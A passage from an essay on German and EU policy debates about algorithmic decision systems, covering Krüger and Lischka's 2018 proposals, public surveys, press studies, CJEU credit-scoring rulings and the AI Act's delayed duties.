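As Krüger and Lischka read the regulation, these additional rights apply only where software decides by itself and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, with some exceptions. They do not apply when a judge reads a COMPAS score and then passes sentence. (European judges later interpreted the rules more broadly for credit scores.) Krüger and Lischka wanted lawmakers to extend the duties to software that advises humans, which they considered far more common than software that decides alone. New York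 had made no such distinction in its rules for city agencies.

In April 2018 the lawyers Stephan Dreyer and Wolfgang Schulz published an analysis of the regulation, commissioned by the foundation's project. They found that it protects individuals better than groups. Wider coverage would not close this gap, because data protection gives each person rights over data about that person, but discrimination often becomes visible only when someone compares many people.

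The invented bank might refuse 20 percent of men and 30 percent of women because more of the women have recently changed jobs or returned to work after having a child. Each woman could request her own data and find every entry correct. Her right of access does not cover the two refusal rates, so she may never suspect that the points for years in a job put women at a disadvantage. Someone with access to all the bank's decisions could quickly find the pattern.

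This is why Krüger and Lischka are interested in lawsuits by associations. They quote the legal scholar Gerald Spindler, who argued that individuals have too little incentive and information to enforce data protection law themselves. Kyle Behm's experience with the hiring tests fits this argument. The German term *Verbandsklagerecht* means that an association may bring a case itself. The English edition misleadingly calls this a "class-action right", but in an American class action, one or more members of a group sue on behalf of the rest.

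Krüger and Lischka quote two proposals for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency by a panel that evaluated Germany's equal treatment act in 2016. The first would let the agency sue in the public interest even if nobody knew of a specific victim. A judgment that the law had been broken would then count as evidence in later lawsuits by individuals. The second, more limited proposal would let the agency ask the court to declare a practice unlawful, with the agreement of people directly affected but without claiming anything on their behalf.

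Krüger and Lischka ask only for a review of the agency's role and its expansion "as appropriate". In a heading in their conclusion, they call on lawmakers to give associations the right to sue, but in the text beneath it they say only that it is reasonable to consider this. The article that introduced the paper listed a right for the agency to sue among its concrete ideas, without this reservation.

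### Who would examine the systems

The proposals on review and oversight are just as cautious. The table separates the paper's recommendations from what it reports from others or leaves undecided.

| Subject | Recommendation | Reported from others or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Access for reviewers | Change civil, copyright and security law so that outsiders can test systems | How far trade secrets should give way in a given case |
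| Objections | Human review, a hearing and an appeal against serious decisions | How the procedure would run |
| Group lawsuits | Consider a right to sue for associations; review the anti-discrimination agency's role | The 2016 panel's two kinds of lawsuit |
| Public oversight | Identify the systems that need it and assign responsibility | A licensing authority, an "algorithm TÜV" or a rating agency |
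| Civic watchdogs | Fund them effectively | Which organisations to support |
| Algorithm agency | Give one body the tasks that cut across sectors, and build expertise in existing authorities | Its exact powers |
| Impact assessments | Develop rules for them | Voluntary or compulsory |
| Professional ethics | Set minimum standards for the design process | How to make them binding on so many professions |

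Giving reviewers access partly meant removing legal risks. Researchers testing whether a website treats black and white users differently may need to create test accounts or collect many pages automatically, and either can breach the site's terms of use. In January 2018 a US appeals court ruled that such a breach was not a crime. In Germany, however, the Bundestag was considering a bill on "digital trespassing", which Krüger and Lischka feared would make this kind of research punishable.

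Volunteers can supply some data without this risk. Before the 2017 German election, AlgorithmWatch asked people to install a browser extension that passed on their Google results for 16 search terms, mostly the names of leading politicians and parties. Up to 600 people a day took part. The results varied somewhat by region but showed little sign of strong personalisation. The volunteers were not representative of the population, which Krüger and Lischka saw as a reason to require operators in certain fields to allow standardised research.

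They propose "qualified transparency", in which a closed group of experts examines a system and keeps its details confidential, so operators don't have to publish everything. This would suit the invented bank, because an examiner could calculate the refusal rates for men and women without revealing the formula to competitors. It works only if the examiners are independent and may publish their conclusions.

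On public oversight, Krüger and Lischka mostly ask questions: which sectors use such systems, which authorities already supervise those sectors, and where systems need approval in advance and where a later check is enough. They recommend that limited staff go first to the systems with the greatest risks. Starting with these questions is sensible, but it means the paper contains no design for an inspectorate.

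Krüger and Lischka are a little more definite about an agency for algorithmic systems. It would follow technical developments, classify systems by risk, develop standards and identify which systems need an audit, a certificate or a ban. They write in the main text that a central agency "should" take on some of these tasks, but in the conclusion only that an agency "could" do so. Most of the authors they cite wanted an advisory body. The American lawyer Andrew Tutt wanted one that could also keep dangerous algorithms off the market until it had approved them. Krüger and Lischka's conclusion lists approval as a possible function of the agency, but they do not say which systems would need it.

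A central agency would not replace specialists. An examiner has to understand how medicines work to judge software used in pharmacology, so Krüger and Lischka also want more expertise in existing authorities. They expect recruitment to be difficult because companies offer better pay and careers.

### Openness and legal duties in practice

Krüger and Lischka write that having duties to inform is different from putting them into effect. Several of their examples support this, including OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. It had a serious security flaw called Heartbleed for years. Anyone could read the source code, but too few people had the time and money to check it. When the flaw became known in 2014, it emerged that essentially one full-time employee maintained the program. Large internet companies then began to pay for developers and audits.

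The Australian welfare agency Centrelink used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits, and it automatically sent out repayment demands, at least 20,000 of which were wrong. People spent months getting the errors corrected, and each could have taken the demand for an isolated mistake. The public debate began when organisations representing those affected collected the cases and took them to the press. Krüger and Lischka conclude that watchdogs need money for collecting cases and going to court as well as for technical analysis. They disclose in a footnote that the Bertelsmann Stiftung was itself funding AlgorithmWatch at the time.

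A right to human review can also be less effective than it seems. According to research that Krüger and Lischka cite, including a study of Polish job centres, staff who are allowed to depart from a program's recommendation rarely do. One major reason is the time it takes to justify a different decision. A human reviewer might therefore still refuse the woman her loan. To prevent this, a bank could give its reviewers enough time and not count reversals against them.

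Krüger and Lischka's proposal is least detailed on the objection procedure. They found little in the international debate on how to run one, and their own proposal sets no deadline for an answer, does not say who has to prove that a rating is wrong, and does not require the reviewer to be independent of the department that made the decision. Delays matter especially when software keeps changing. They quote the legal scholar Mario Martini, who warned that a court ruling two years after a discriminatory decision may concern a version of the program that no longer exists.

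## 2018 to 2026: reception in Germany and the law that followed

Krüger and Lischka wanted citizens to debate the goals of algorithmic systems. In May 2018, the month their paper appeared, the foundation also published a survey suggesting that most Germans had hardly thought about such systems, *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen weiß und denkt* (Fischer and Petersen 2018). The Allensbach polling institute interviewed 1,221 people aged 16 or over face to face in January 2018. It used quotas for region, age, sex and occupation so that the sample resembled the population.

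Of those interviewed, 72 percent had heard the word "algorithm", but only 10 percent said they knew fairly well how algorithms work. People knew least about some of the uses that matter most for *Teilhabe*. 55 percent knew that algorithms choose online advertisements, but only 35 percent knew that they screen job applicants, and only 18 percent knew that they estimate an offender's risk of reoffending.

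Respondents' attitudes to algorithms were much clearer than their knowledge of them. Most (79 percent) preferred that humans make decisions about them, while 6 percent preferred algorithms. When employers screen applicants, 49 percent did not want a computer even to make suggestions, and 54 percent rejected such suggestions in cases involving offenders. Stricter controls were supported by 63 percent, and 73 percent favoured a ban on decisions that algorithms make alone.

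Fischer and Petersen treat most of these answers as spontaneous reactions, not settled opinions. When they asked whether algorithms bring more opportunities or more risks, 46 percent were undecided, compared with the 10 or at most 20 percent usual in polling. Support for a ban also fits badly with other answers, since 57 percent were happy to let a computer manage a warehouse alone. Many people presumably had decisions about humans in mind when they supported a ban. Ignorance does not explain the unease, however, because respondents with at least a rough idea of how algorithms work agreed with more of both the positive and the negative statements about them, and were slightly keener than average on most of the proposed controls.

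### Who took up the papers

The early citations come largely from people close to the project. In *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann*, Krafft and Zweig (2018) cite Lischka and Klingel on credit scoring, but Zweig had already written for the foundation and published with Lischka. Tobias Knobloch of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank now called interface, recommended the 2017 paper as a good overview of scoring while he was running a joint project with the foundation.

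Initiative D21, a German association concerned with digital society, made similar demands in June 2019. Balkow and Eckardt (2019), in *Denkimpuls Digitale Ethik*, write that a duty to undergo external audits would make systems easier to understand, and they want auditors to publish their results. Where a decision affects *Teilhabe*, they insist on a way to object outside the operator's complaints procedure. This is stricter than Krüger and Lischka's proposal, which did not require an independent reviewer. Balkow and Eckardt cite Zweig's paper for the foundation, which links them to the project but does not show that they took these demands from Lischka.

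The federal government's Data Ethics Commission also reached conclusions close to the foundation's. In its October 2019 report, the commission proposed five levels of regulation, from no special rules for harmless systems to a ban on those with an unacceptable potential for harm. It also wanted rules for software that merely shapes a human decision, and a national centre of expertise to support existing authorities. Krüger and Lischka had asked for something similar on each point, but so had others, and Zweig had a more direct route into politics as an expert member of the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI.

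Politicians were also calling for transparency before the 2018 paper. Krafft and Zweig list calls in 2017 from the federal justice minister, Heiko Maas, and two state-level politicians. The citations show that Lischka's work circulated among specialists, many of whom worked together, but not that it changed a government decision. Similar wording is weak evidence that it did, because Zweig, AlgorithmWatch and American scholars had published many of the same ideas first.

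### Did the debate dwell on dangers?

Knobloch liked the 2017 paper but not the debate around it. Early in 2018, in interface's *Algorithmen fürs Gemeinwohl* ("Algorithms for the Common Good"), he complained that discussion of algorithms had become almost irrationally negative. One of his examples was Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which appeared in German as "Attack of the Algorithms". He conceded real harm, such as unfair parole decisions, but thought critics neglected what software does better than people. He observed that when traffic lights fail and police officers take over, a jam always builds up in some direction. He also argued that people can program the values in an algorithm and check its results afterwards, and that building one forces them to state assumptions they had never written down.

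The traffic light is a convenient example because the jam is visible. Lischka and Klingel demanded falsifiability because nobody sees when a hiring test rejects someone who would have been a good employee. Knobloch did say that checking is possible "at least in principle", which is compatible with their position if somebody actually does the checking. His complaint also doesn't fit the 2017 paper especially well, since the paper included the poverty maps and the lead forecasts.

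Three years later the foundation published figures on press coverage. Fischer and Puschmann, in *Wie Deutschland über Algorithmen schreibt*, studied about 18,000 articles published in national newspapers and on specialist websites between January 2005 and June 2020. A program sorted the articles into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. Human coders then read a random sample of 300 articles and 1,000 tweets and recorded details a program would easily miss, such as an article's tone and whom it quoted.

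| In the 300 articles | Share |
|---|---|
| Mainly about opportunities and benefits | 42% |
| Mainly about risks and problems | 12% |
| Quote someone from business | 37% |
| Quote a politician | 7% |
| Quote someone from civil society | 4% |

These numbers are evidence against Knobloch's view, at least for the press as a whole. They are also evidence against what Fischer herself wrote with Petersen in 2018, that worry about risks often dominated media coverage. Knobloch may have been thinking of books and policy papers, which the study did not cover.

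A third of the articles contained recommendations. Most of these called for users and the public to learn more about algorithms; far fewer called for oversight or regulation. Fischer and Puschmann conclude that journalists should give civil society more space and that responsibility must not rest on individuals alone.

The foundation was assessing a debate in which it took part. According to the foreword, the project aimed to make the debate more factual and add the common good to it, and the study then found that the common good was missing. That does not make the counts wrong, but some of the categories could mislead. For example, "Google" was among the largest topics, but 578 of the 4,917 specialist articles came from a blog devoted to Google. The share of social and political topics fell over the years, but this group included "science and research", which accounted for much of the fall.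 The results on tone and quotations do not depend on these groupings. The figures do not measure whether the foundation's own work had any effect.

### Opaque long before machine learning

The writer Kathrin Passig's essay *50 Jahre Black Box* (2017), published in the German cultural magazine Merkur, challenged the many articles that treated incomprehensible software as a product of recent machine learning. She traced the complaint back to 1967, when Marvin Minsky wrote that several programmers working on one program would soon produce something none of them fully understood. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter to incomprehensible programs in 1976. He thought nobody could grasp a simulation of the world economy that ran to about 10,000 lines of code, about a fifth the length of an average iPhone app in 2013.

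Demanding that software become transparent again is futile if it never was transparent. Passig preferred the methods engineers already use. Aircraft makers have separate teams write different programs for the same critical task, so that a single mistake is unlikely to affect all of them. Testers can also feed a system many inputs, including odd ones, and examine the outputs.

She also distrusted explanations. In one program, one system named the bird in a photograph without giving reasons, and a second then described a yellow body and a black cheek patch to match the name. A company with something to hide could do the same, and people would no longer notice that a real explanation was missing. This problem is more serious for the counterfactual explanations that Krüger and Lischka discussed than for their demand for outside testing.

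Passig's weaker argument is that software should face no stricter standard than the human brain, which is also opaque. This overlooks Lischka and Klingel's point about hiring tests that many employers share. Passig came close to that point herself when she explained that makers of such systems have little incentive to reduce errors, because the errors affect people one at a time and those people often cannot go elsewhere. A prisoner cannot choose another risk score, and there is only one Schufa. Eurozine later published the essay in English.

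Krafft and Zweig show how much testing from outside can reveal. The maker of COMPAS gave its quality as 70 percent, meaning that when a person who reoffended is paired with one who did not, the first has the higher score in 70 percent of cases. That would help someone who had to choose between the two, but a judge sees one defendant at a time and needs to know what share of people with high scores go on to reoffend.

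The two measures can differ widely. In one of their examples, 100 people are ranked by score from highest to lowest, and the ten who reoffend are in positions 4, 5, 19, 20, 21, 35, 36, 59, 60 and 66. Pairing each of these ten with each of the other 90 gives 900 pairs, and the order is right for 630 of them, or 70 percent. But only two of the ten people with the highest scores reoffend. The real data for serious offences were much the same, with 70 percent of pairs in the right order but a reoffending rate of 20 percent in the high-risk group, as ProPublica had found.

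Krafft and Zweig did this without needing any code, but they relied on data that ProPublica had collected and published. They concluded that outside tests are not enough for systems used by the state, and that authorities should ensure quality during development so that the public does not have to discover the faults.

### Guidelines without enforcement

In 2019 the foundation and iRights.Lab, a Berlin think tank, published the Algo.Rules, nine voluntary rules for people who develop algorithmic systems and for their managers. The rules include defining who is responsible, documenting goals and expected effects, and giving people a way to complain. Krüger and Lischka had preferred this kind of code, which deals with procedure.

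Veronika Thiel spent part of that year collecting ethics guidelines for AlgorithmWatch. *Viel Lärm um Wenig* ("Much Ado about Little"), which she published in 2020, counts 109 guidelines from 95 organisations. Many came from bodies with no power to bind anyone, so it is fairer to judge the 32 that, by Thiel's definition, should have had some means of enforcement. Three of these clearly had one, and four more mentioned supervision without specifying its powers. Thiel suspected that most companies were producing empty words. Apple belonged to an association whose members promised to protect privacy, yet Apple staff listened to recordings of people using the voice assistant Siri, and the company stopped only after a public outcry.

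The criticism in Thiel's article also applies to the Algo.Rules, though she does not discuss them. The best defence is that rules written by outsiders can become binding later. Thiel herself suggested that governments could make compliance with ethical rules a condition of buying software. If a public buyer wrote the Algo.Rules into a contract, a supplier that offered no complaints channel would be in breach.

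In January 2020 the Bertelsmann Stiftung narrowed its "Ethics of Algorithms" project to control, diversity and opportunities for the common good. In September 2022 it replaced the project with a larger one called reframe[Tech], explaining on the new project's website that "we need more than a discussion on the ethics of algorithmic systems". Julia Gundlach and Lajla Fetic, not Lischka, signed the announcement.

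### Credit scores before the European judges

By then a German court had referred another dispute about Schufa to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender had turned down a loan applicant because of a Schufa score. As in the case that ended in 2014, Schufa explained its method only in outline and kept the weights secret. It also argued that the data protection regulation's rights against automated decisions did not apply to it, because it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

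The judges rejected this defence in December 2023. They ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could be left without an explanation, because the bank had not calculated the score and the agency would not have to explain it. Scoring remains lawful under certain conditions, such as the person's explicit consent. The person can then state their case, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

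The ruling partly achieves what Krüger and Lischka asked lawmakers to do in 2018, which was to extend these rights to software that advises humans. It may not apply if a bank employee treats the score as one consideration among several, and the applicant will rarely know how much weight the employee gave the score.

A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned explanations. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judges held that the customer was entitled to learn, in understandable form, which procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but they suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be. She could also demand a copy of her data, which would give her a chance of spotting mistakes that such an explanation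 can hide.

The judges ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The German plaintiff of 2014 would have been much better off under this rule. The rule resembles the "qualified transparency" that Krüger and Lischka proposed, but it starts with one person's request and does not require an examiner to compare refusal rates for men and women.

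### The AI Act and its delay

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more of the 2018 list. It classes software used for purposes such as hiring, university admission or credit scoring as high-risk. Public bodies, and banks that score borrowers, must assess how such systems affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must describe who may be harmed, how humans will supervise the system and how people can complain. Krüger and Lischka had wavered over whether such assessments should be voluntary or compulsory.

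However, ordinary private employers do not have to make this assessment, so the requirement would not have applied to the supermarkets and restaurants that rejected Kyle Behm. Operators also write the assessment themselves and report it to an authority, whereas Ben Shneiderman had wanted an independent body to review it. They do not have to question the system's purpose in it, so New York could have completed one for its system for allocating school places without asking whether satisfying preferences was the right goal.

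The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers decisions that humans make with the help of software, the extension Krüger and Lischka had asked for.

As of December 2026, most of this does not yet apply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation also depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it sooner. Until then, a rejected borrower has to use data protection law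 and the two judgments.

The German government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, as the central supervisory authority. Its bill combines a central office for coordination and expertise with specialist authorities, such as the financial regulator BaFin for banks. Krüger and Lischka had recommended much the same division of labour, though they did not specify the agency's powers.

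Lawmakers went further on group lawsuits than on access for researchers. Since October 2023, German consumer associations have been able to sue companies for compensation on behalf of many consumers. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, but not from credit agencies or makers of hiring tests.

Several of the 2018 demands have therefore become law, or will in 2027, but this is not evidence that Lischka's papers caused the change. The two judgments interpret a regulation that the EU adopted in 2016, before the project published anything, and both cases began with complaints by individuals.

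Technology has also changed in a way the project did not expect. In 2017, Lischka and Klingel set general AI aside as fiction, and a year later Fischer and Petersen wrote that a program trained to play chess had to start afresh to learn Monopoly. General-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and assess job applications without retraining for each task. An assessment by the developer alone is therefore less useful, because one customer may use a model to draft letters while another uses the same model to rank job applicants. An employer who uses it to rank applicants sets the goal by telling the model what a good applicant looks like.
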